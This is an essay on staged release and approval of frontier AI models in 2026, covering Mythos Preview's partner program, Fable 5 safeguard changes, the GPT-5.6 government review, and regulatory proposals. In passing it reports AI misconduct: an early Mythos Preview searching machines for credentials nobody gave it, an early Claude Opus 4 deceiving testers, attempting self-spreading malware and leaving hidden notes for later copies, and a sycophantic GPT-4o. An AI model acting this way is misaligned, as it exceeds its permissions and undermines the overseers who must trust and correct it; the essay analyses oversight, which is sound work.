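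The drawback is the time this takes. The preview would need to run for 30 days to have a 95% chance of revealing the fault, and a one-week preview would miss it about half the time. A developer that announces a short preview should therefore state how rare a fault it expects to find.

### Mythos Preview's first 200 organizations

The best-documented example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic did this because of the model's hacking ability, and noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a test without some of the browser's usual defenses. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network that would have taken an expert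 more than ten hours, but failed in a simulation of industrial control systems.

Project Glasswing is a program for securing important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the launch partners and mentions more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

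On June 2, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing from about 50 organizations to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Before getting access, each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement doesn't list.

Anthropic monitored the partners' use for three kinds of cyber activity: clearly prohibited work such as writing computer worms, high-risk work such as writing exploits, and ordinary work such as looking for vulnerabilities. It blocked none of these, because defenders need to do much of the same work as attackers. The safeguards at this stage were therefore the choice of partners and the monitoring.

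### What defenders gained

The strongest argument for this stage is that it gave defenders a head start. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or roughly 180 a day since the launch. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. The programmer Simon Willison, who did not have access, called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

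However, a flaw can cause harm until its owner repairs it. Anthropic reported that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. If the partners found 180 flaws a day and repaired 50, the backlog would grow by 130 a day, and each new partner could make it grow faster. The number of flaws repaired would therefore be better evidence for widening access than the number found.

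The choice of partners is harder to defend. Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also launch partners, compete with security companies that were left out. In June, Anthropic gave a public reason for its choices, estimating that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. But it also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need such tools, and 200 is at most about one in a thousand of those. Published criteria would let an excluded hospital or security company see why it had to wait. They would be just as useful when a government helps choose the first users, as it did for GPT-5.6.

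### What a small group cannot show

A carefully chosen group can also make a model look safer than it is. Small pilots with outside partners produced no reports of serious misbehavior by Mythos Preview, while Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in its own, much broader use. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its account of the 24-hour review before internal use. Limiting the test to a few people reduced the risk, but also the variety of situations in which the model could go wrong.

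Anthropic learned even less from the partner stage about the safeguards it would need for the public. The cyber filter blocked nothing at that stage, so nobody could find out how easily attackers might get past it. Amazon's cloud division had Mythos Preview from April, but Amazon's researchers could not report a way past Fable 5's safeguards until those safeguards existed. Anthropic also based its bug bounty on models that were already generally available.

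In the April announcement that Willison quotes, Anthropic sensibly proposed to fill this gap by trying new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model, which would do less damage than a stronger model if the safeguards failed. A developer can thus stage its safeguards separately from its models. Success with a weaker model is incomplete evidence that the safeguards will hold on a stronger one, because attackers will work harder to break into it.

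### Pressure to widen access

The condition for ending the restriction was vague. In April, Anthropic wrote that it had to "make progress" on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. On June 2 it wrote that general access would need highly robust safeguards, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 to the public on June 9.

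Anthropic may have finished the classifiers that week, or it may have meant that no safeguard was yet both strong and precise. The second explanation fits its admission that it had put coverage ahead of precision. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, said the company felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". But confidence is not an entry condition, and without a required test result, outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had met the standard or Anthropic had changed it.

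Anthropic was certainly under pressure to move it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months had passed since Anthropic judged all existing safeguards insufficient. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier in June. In October, Amodei wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. That is good evidence that Anthropic gave up a real advantage by waiting, and it also shows how damaging another month's delay would have been.

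A developer can resist this pressure by writing the exit conditions before the stage begins. For a preview, they might be 300,000 monitored sessions, no unexplained serious incident, and a success rate for outside attackers no higher than a stated maximum. The developer should also decide in advance what it will do if the evidence is still unclear on the planned date. Otherwise access will tend to widen by default, because users are waiting and nobody has found a reason to stop.

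### Which changes reopen the decision

An approval covers the system that the evidence described, including its tools, limits and safeguards. If a later change could make a claim behind the approval false, the developer needs a new decision before users get the change. If the change affects what users or monitors see but is unlikely to raise the risk, the developer only needs to give notice. The table applies these rules to common updates.

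| Change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Further training that may add dangerous abilities or alter behavior | New decision |
| A tool that lets the model act in new places, such as a browser logged in to a user's accounts | New decision |
| More computation per answer than the testers allowed | New decision |
| A fine-tuning service for customers | New decision when the service opens, then notice of major changes to its checks |
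| A looser safeguard against serious harm | New decision |
| A tighter safeguard, or a message explaining a refusal | Notice |
| A tool that only formats text, or more computation within the tested range | Neither |

Extra computation is easy to overlook because the model's weights stay the same. With more computation, a model can work on a problem for longer and try more approaches. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview's performance on cyber tasks was still improving at their limit on how much text it could process. It also failed to complete the industrial simulation within that limit. If a developer raised the limit tenfold after approval, that failure would no longer be good evidence that the model could not complete the simulation.

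A model with tools can do things that a text-only model can only suggest, such as running a bad command on a company's servers. During internal use, early versions of Mythos Preview searched computers for passwords and other credentials that nobody had given them. An approval based on tests without network access would not cover this situation.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can undo a model's refusals. A developer cannot run a complete safety review for every customer who fine-tunes a model, but it can approve the fine-tuning service as a whole. The evidence for that approval would come from testers who pose as customers and try to train the refusals away. The approval could require the developer to scan each customer's training data and retest a sample of the resulting models.

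The combined effect of small changes needs its own limit. If each update lets through 10% more harmful requests than the version before it, no single increase looks alarming, but after ten updates the number is about 2.6 times the original (1.1^10). The developer should therefore compare every update with the approved version as well as the previous one.

### Updates under European and Californian rules

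The EU's Code of Practice comes close to this rule. A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. Examples of such grounds include material changes to the model through further training, new tools or more computation per answer. If a deliberate change triggers the update, the signatory must complete the full risk assessment and the new report before it puts the change on the market.

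The Code does not list every loosened safeguard as a trigger for a full assessment. But if the original report relied on a filter to justify the risk, weakening the filter undermines that justification. The developer itself decides whether an update is material, so it could avoid the full assessment by deciding that the update is not, although the Commission could later challenge that decision.

European rules treat changes by other companies differently. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the new version if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. This threshold covers large projects but misses small changes that can still matter, such as a customer removing a model's refusals with a few dozen examples, which uses a tiny fraction of that amount.

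California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The law leaves large developers to decide when a modification is substantial and to explain in their published frameworks how they do so. A developer that considered only new abilities could fail to count weakening a filter as a substantial modification. As with a first release, the report notifies outsiders but gives them no time to object.

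It also matters which document contains the definition, because a promise about updates is easier for the state to enforce if it appears in the document that the law covers. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as evidence that a company may write one document for the law and another "for real". That may be too cynical, since a legal document and a working policy have different purposes.

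### Changing Fable 5's safeguards after launch

Anthropic had to change one of Fable 5's safeguards almost immediately. At launch on June 9, users saw a notice when the classifiers passed a request about biology or cybersecurity to the older Claude Opus 4.8, but for work on building frontier language models, they got a weaker answer without warning. AI Central's *Grounded* traces this to a paragraph on page 13 of the 319-page system card and describes Fable 5 as degrading its own output, while Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a less capable model took over.

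Developers objected within hours, and on June 10 Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible. Users would see when Opus 4.8 took over, and businesses using the API would get a reason for each refusal. The company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction, citing its ban on using the model to create competing systems and the danger that foreign adversaries could use Claude to improve their chips.

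Under the rule above, this change needed notice but probably not a new approval. Visible refusals help someone work out what a filter blocks, but a hidden limit does more damage because it distorts the evidence a release is supposed to produce. Someone measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research could have recorded the weaker answers and concluded that the model was less capable than it was.

Anthropic also narrowed Fable 5's biology filters that summer. It had chosen at launch to start with broad filters and make them more precise later, and legitimate biologists had good reason to want the change. But a narrower filter can let through dangerous requests along with harmless ones, so someone should have to approve the change.

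Under Anthropic's policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer would presumably approve a change that narrows a model's filter. But narrowing the filter does not make the model more capable, so the duty to publish an analysis between risk reports does not apply, and Anthropic can make the change without publishing who approved it or on what evidence. Anthropic has promised to keep its biology classifiers at least as robust as the first ones, which provides a standard for judging the change.

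One useful test is to replay old requests through the new filter. As an invented example, suppose the new filter would allow 12,000 requests that the old one blocked in a month. If biologists read 3,000 of these at random and find nothing dangerous, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. Up to about 12 dangerous requests a month could still get through. If the requests are for help with weapons, 12 may be too many, and the developer should have experts check all 12,000.

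Replaying old traffic also misses people who never sent a request because they expected the filter to block it. The developer should therefore have a red team attack the new filter before users get it and compare the results with those for the old one. A manager whose sales depend on fewer refusals should not be the one who approves the change.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Developers might be slow to repair filters if every retrained filter needed a new approval. The FDA can avoid a similar problem with medical devices by authorizing predetermined change control plans, a power it gained in the 2022 act that also tightened accelerated drug approval. A company submits the plan with its device, and the FDA reviews them together. The company may then make the planned changes without a new application.

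In its guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks the company to describe the specific changes it intends to make. The FDA also asks for a protocol that covers collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and installing the update, and that states the results the update must achieve. Finally, the company is asked to assess the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

A company that makes software to flag possible strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it each year on images from new scanners. The plan could require every new version to catch, say, at least 92% of strokes on a set of scans that the engineers have never seen. Only a version that meets this threshold can go to hospitals at once. If the company wants the software to look for tumors as well, it has to go back to the FDA, because that is a new use.

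Much of this would work for a general-purpose model's safeguards. A plan could allow a developer to retrain its biology filter at any time if outside testers find the new version lets through no more attacks than the approved one. It could also permit more computation up to a tested maximum, or new tools from a list of those the testers have tried. The developer would still notify the reviewer of each change, and an auditor could check the results afterwards.

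The method works much less well for the model itself. The stroke software has one purpose, and doctors know what a mistake looks like, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses, and further training can change its behavior in unintended ways. After GPT-6.1 had failed on honesty and staying within its limits, OpenAI found in early tests that both GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra. A plan that tested only for honesty would have missed that fault.

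The required results also go out of date because people who want to misuse a model look for whatever its latest filter misses. Software that detects strokes does not have this problem, since strokes do not adapt to avoid detection. A change plan for AI would have to require testing each update against new attacks, and it would have to expire early, perhaps after six months. It should exclude major retraining and any change that gives the model a new way to act in the world.

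### Anthropic's pauses and its 14-day wait

The pause on general release is the delay in Amodei's essay of November 30, 2026 that affects the public most directly. Anthropic had found that the misuse classifiers it wants to improve before that release were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It had also delayed one model's full internal deployment while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

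The six-week delay applied to the training of a later model, although CyberScoop's headline presents it as a delay to a public release. Amodei gave no end date for the release pause. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also mentions the recent updates to both lines. The pause must therefore have begun after that date or applied to other models.

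This is the right order for handling a known weakness in a safeguard, and Anthropic deserves credit for giving up sales to follow it. But the condition has the same fault as the one for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough. If it published a maximum for successful attacks, others could check that decision.

Whenever Anthropic trains a model that goes beyond the current frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in capabilities research, which aims to make later models more powerful. Work on safety and security is exempt. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment, which Anthropic is adopting "as an experiment". The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, which is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants lawmakers to require.

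The two-week wait could serve as an extra stage of internal use. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's worst behavior only after the 24-hour review, and two weeks of monitored work on other tasks would give the company more time to notice such problems. But the wait starts when training ends, so Anthropic may spend some of it on tests it would have run anyway. The model also doesn't have to pass a test at the end of the wait. Requiring one would make the wait a safety check as well as a delay.

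Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can observe the wait, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research rather than capabilities research. The objection is fair for the public, but the METR evaluators who work inside the company are better able to check, provided their access includes records of how researchers use each model.

Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, finds the offer of a 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI systems begin to improve themselves. Six waits add up to 84 days, and the real delay would probably be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model in the meantime.

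The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of the 14-day wait in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). It estimates that if the wait applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

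Anthropic separately delayed the start of pretraining, the long first phase of a model's training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. This delay has a much smaller effect in the same model. Lifland reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect. Research continues while the training run waits, so the company loses far less than six weeks of progress.

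The pretraining delay may be more useful as time for repairs. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal, according to Mathur. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Protection against theft has to be in place before the weights exist, since Anthropic cannot take back a stolen copy. Whether six weeks is enough depends on how many serious weaknesses remain in January, and Amodei has said Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then.

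## When advice works as approval and approval as advice

Anthropic imposed its November pauses on itself and can end them when it likes. OpenAI had less freedom with GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, although no law required it to ask for permission. Written rules are a poor guide to who controls a release. Officials held back GPT-5.6 for two weeks even though they had no veto. In the case of GPT-4, a safety board with a veto reviewed one early test only after the test had taken place.

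### GPT-5.6 and the White House request

By late June, OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, then asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

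The preview opened on June 26 to about 20 companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

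OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers more mildly to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI still objected to the arrangement, writing that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It cooperated because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

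OpenAI also gave its own reason for starting small, which was that its cybersecurity tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had stayed below the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working one. But Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch, so the request must have been the deciding reason.

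CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 OpenAI announced a public launch for that Thursday. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light", and OpenAI described it the same way. A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release are entirely up to the companies.

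OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government, but he did not detail them (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, 2026). Quartz (2026) adds only that federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The company may have strengthened a filter, closed some accounts or rewritten a document. A major redesign is unlikely because the launch came 13 days after the preview began, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had told employees he hoped for.

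The six tests give different answers for this release depending on whether one reads the executive order or follows the events.

| Test | Under the executive order | In June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can officials stop the release? | No | OpenAI gave up its planned public launch when they asked |
| What if they stay silent? | The release goes ahead | OpenAI waited until it had an answer |
| Must the developer respond to findings? | No | OpenAI sent staff to Washington and made changes |
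| What does it cost to refuse? | Nothing | Possibly export controls like those on Fable 5 |
| Are the criteria public? | No | No |
| Can the developer appeal? | No | No |

OpenAI therefore faced something close to an approval process, without the published criteria and right of appeal that usually come with one. The evidence for a real veto is incomplete because OpenAI never tested what would happen if it refused.

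### The framework that stayed private

The administration presented such requests as a stopgap until it had a proper procedure. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 3 that the voluntary framework required by the June order was finished, but that the White House would not disclose its contents. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not, which makes withholding it harder to justify. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

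The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it remained unpublished on October 13. The unknowns it lists include which models the framework covers and who has access to the framework.

Keeping the benchmarks secret is defensible, since a published list of hacking tests could help developers train for them and attackers learn from them. But there is no good reason to keep the procedure secret, because knowing how long a review takes, whom to contact and what happens after a bad result doesn't teach a developer how to attack a power grid. Withholding these details gives the three companies that saw the draft an advantage over a smaller competitor that has to guess.

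The procedure may also take longer than the government's 30 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that public release typically follows a separate partner phase. If a developer used the full 30 days and then ran a 13-day preview, as long as GPT-5.6's, the public would wait 43 days. For a model with a successor due in five months, that is more than a quarter of its time as the newest version.

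### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now decides which standards models must meet, who gets early access to the models and when the public may use them. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, relies heavily on the fact that OpenAI accepted the government's request two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models. It interprets those controls as an implicit threat to every other developer.

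Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system involuntary licensing and says nobody, including the administration, knows what the requirements are. According to PYMNTS, a former technology adviser to President Biden told Politico it was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed officials for not hiring the necessary experts earlier.

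Not all the critics object to the restrictions themselves. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but it objects that a secret procedure is easy to abuse. An administration could name its own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's, and nobody outside would know.

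OpenAI CEO Sam Altman confirmed in July that discussions about a government stake in the company were continuing, according to Quartz, though he disputed details of earlier reports. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would profit from clearing OpenAI's models faster than its competitors' models. Published criteria would make such favoritism easier to detect, though they would not remove the conflict of interest.

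Defenders of the order reply that it forbids what the critics describe. International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) quotes the center's scholar Kristian Stout praising the order for rejecting mandatory licensing and keeping review voluntary. The companies chose to take part, and OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before the controls on Fable 5. This is good evidence that OpenAI shared the model willingly, but much weaker evidence that it willingly accepted a list of 20 customers.

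Even Stout warned on June 2 that a review built on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later" and favor large companies that can withstand the delay. His warning looked plausible within a month. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested on June 16 that the Fable 5 ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

Just Security argues against alarm because courts would quickly stop a permit system with no basis in statute. But a court can act only if someone sues. OpenAI wanted to launch within weeks, and a lawsuit could have taken months and angered the officials testing its model. An informal request can therefore go unchallenged because the company best placed to sue has good reasons to comply.

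The defenders are right about the law, but the GPT-5.6 release worked the way the critics say it did. The evidence from that summer consists of one order and one request, which is too little to justify the term "licensing system". The term will become accurate if developers routinely wait for an answer before they launch.

### A request about British testing, and India's advisory

A government can also weaken another country's advisers by asking companies not to cooperate with them. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute before release, but had reversed that decision by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The article is a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report, and the administration and the two companies did not immediately comment,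 so the evidence is limited.

The request would have harmed safety because the institute is good at breaking safeguards, as it showed with Fable 5, and sees models only by agreement. If it gets a model only after release, criminals can look for the same weaknesses at the same time.

On March 1, 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. The government had no clear legal power to require this permission. The advisory also told platforms to label such models as fallible and to report on their compliance within 15 days.

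The advisory contained no criteria for granting permission, no deadline for the government's answer and no way to appeal. Startups and investors protested. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a minister of state in the ministry, said the rule was aimed at large platforms, not startups, and acknowledged that the advisory was not legally binding. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that still required labels but not permission.

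India called its rule a permission requirement but could not sustain it for more than two weeks. The White House got a developer to wait for permission while denying that it required any. The outcomes probably differed because of what each government could do to a company that refused. The US Commerce Department had just shown that it could take a leading model off the market in a day.

### Testers overruled on GPT-4o

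Inside companies, warnings and required approvals more often fail by having too little effect. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through the company's launch process, which had no test for sycophancy. The new version did well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users, but some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the encouraging results than to the testers' vague impression and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

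The testers had no veto, and they could not express their concern in the form the decision-makers trusted. Their evidence concerned the model's actual fault, while some of the numbers were misleading. Users tend to like flattery, so a flattering model can score well in a trial that measures whether they like its answers.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the other measurements look good. Advice like the testers' could therefore stop a release, but someone at OpenAI would still have to decide whether a tester's unease is serious enough. A stricter rule would automatically delay a launch by a week if, say, two expert testers objected, to give the company time to build the missing test.

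### The joint safety board with Microsoft

Unlike the testers, who only had a right to be heard, OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board had formal power over releases. OpenAI told the British government in 2023 that the board approves decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability. The board therefore counts as an approver under the first of the six tests.

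In June 2024, The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, then confirmed that a small number of users had received results from it. It said the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later.

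Microsoft bypassed the safety board in that case, but OpenAI's directors have also described problems at OpenAI. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, a director, asked for the records, she found that the safety board had approved only one.

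Nobody has shown that the Indian test hurt anyone, and a small trial is a sensible way to learn about a model. But approval given after a test cannot prevent any harm the test causes. The board relied on staff at two companies to bring decisions to it, and it apparently had no way to notice when they did not. A technical lock would have made its veto harder to avoid. For example, engineers could have needed a code from the board to connect a new model to a public product.

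### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic handled a warning better in the spring of 2025, though not perfectly. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming and found that it deceived people more readily than any other model Apollo had studied. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version internally or externally.

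Apollo's advice had no legal force. Anthropic printed it in the model's system card and explained that the early version followed harmful instructions far too readily, partly because the company had accidentally left a set of examples out of its training. Anthropic changed the training and released a later version on May 22. Apollo itself thought the attempts at sabotage would probably have failed in practice.

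Apollo, an outside evaluator, reported a fault, and Anthropic found a cause, repaired it, tested again and then released the model. That order was sound, but the second test was the weak point. Anthropic repeated some of the most worrying experiments itself and concluded that the final model was no more prone to strategic deception than other models already in use. It did not ask Apollo to formally assess the final version, so Apollo never confirmed that the fault was fixed.

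Apollo's finding was easier to act on than the doubts about GPT-4o because it described specific behavior that Anthropic could reproduce. It also came early enough for retraining. When advice is about an early version, a company can follow it through work it was going to do anyway, rather than having to postpone a launch planned for the next day.

### Pressure on developers and weakness in reviewers

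Officials gain informal power over a release when they can hurt the developer in some other way. Export controls are the clearest example. Investigations are another. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House task force on AI. If that task force asked one of those companies to delay a model voluntarily, the company would also have to consider the investigation.

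The government can also withhold benefits, and Fenwick notes that it is a significant customer for many of these companies. The Defense Department has been trying since February 2026 to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and other developers have surely noticed. This doesn't prove that officials threatened OpenAI in June, but a company with large public contracts can work out the risk of refusing without being threatened.

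Reviewers have less influence when they have too little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine a new model, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Automation may speed up existing tests, but a tester who notices something odd, as happened with GPT-4o, still needs time to find out what it is.

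A condition also becomes advice when nobody can enforce it. The companies that signed the White House Accord "will aim" to have their board committees meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that misses the date breaks no rule, because it promised only to try.

### Five ways to make the power explicit

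Most of these problems arise because no statute specifies who may stop a release. Several proposals would change that, but they differ in when the reviewer acts and what happens if the reviewer is late.

| Proposal | Order of steps | If the deadline passes | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI tests the model and recommends fixes; the developer responds publicly and decides | The developer may release the model without penalty | Nobody can stop a dangerous release |
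| FRONTIER Act | The developer decides; licensed assessors report regularly; the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | A provisional suspension ends after 45 days, a final one after 90 unless renewed | It acts only once catastrophe is imminent |
| Amodei's proposal | The developer assesses the risks before training, internal use and release; a regulator can block each step | The statute would have to say | Officials could abuse the power |
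| "Certified Safe" | A regulator approves large-scale training and later deployment; monitoring follows | The model waits | Nobody can yet say exactly what a safe model must pass |
| Drug-style approval | The developer runs required experiments and applies for a license | The product stays off the market | A model is not a fixed product with foreseeable harms |

### Mandatory tests without a veto

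OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend mitigations but could not approve or block a deployment. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. This would improve on the informal talks about GPT-5.6, after which the public learned neither what the testers found nor what OpenAI changed.

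In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that "mandatory" here means something closer to "advisory". Public criticism and liability may be enough to keep a developer careful about most risks, but they are not enough for a catastrophe, because a lawsuit afterwards does not undo it.

The deadline makes this weakness worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CAISI has two teams, each team takes 20 days to evaluate a model, and the law allows 30 days. If five developers submit models on the same day, the teams finish two by the deadline, and the other three can go on sale untested. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. With one 30-day extension, the teams would finish all five.

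OpenAI's proposal would benefit the company by protecting it from another request like the one in June without giving anyone a veto. But Khan acknowledges that the design rests on a legitimate principle, that no single government censor should stand between a company and the public.

### Licensed assessors and emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte (R-California) introduced in the U.S. House in July, would require the largest developers to hire an independent organization licensed by the Commerce Department. Its assessors would examine the company's safety framework and internal use of models, and report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the assessors what it intends to do, and they would then have seven days to judge whether that is enough.

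The assessors could not block a release. If they found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. Disobedience could bring fines of up to $10 million a day.

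Anthropic would have had clearer rights under this procedure than it had in June. An order would have to describe the danger, the criteria for lifting the order and any repair that could end the danger. The company could ask for a hearing, where the government would have to show adequate evidence. A provisional order could still last 45 days, and during that time courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 each lasted less than three weeks, so both could have ended before an ordinary court challenge was possible.

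The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent improvised orders, but an official who cited a different ground, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals, could argue that the clause does not apply. The bill would not have helped much with GPT-5.6 either, because it gives developers a right to sue and OpenAI preferred to cooperate.

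Another weakness is the standard that the assessors would apply. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer that predicts enormous benefits could justify an enormous risk. A fixed limit on risk would prevent this.

Under the bill, the developer would choose and pay its assessor, but the assessor must be independent of the industry and the government could revoke its license. Discussing a similar part of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan argues that there are so few frontier laboratories, roughly five, that the government could assess them itself. That might be faster than building a new private profession, and it would remove the assessor's conflict of interest.

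The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers. This ban would take effect on enactment, but the federal duty to publish a safety framework would begin a year later. If courts read the ban as covering California's SB 53, developers could be free of both SB 53 and the federal duty for that year. Congress can avoid the gap by starting the ban and the federal duty on the same day. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

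### Power to block

Anthropic has asked for stronger government powers than OpenAI has. Khan describes Anthropic's June 2026 framework as a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail. Amodei's November proposal also covers training and internal use, the stages at which Mythos Preview's worst incidents and the Hugging Face breach happened.

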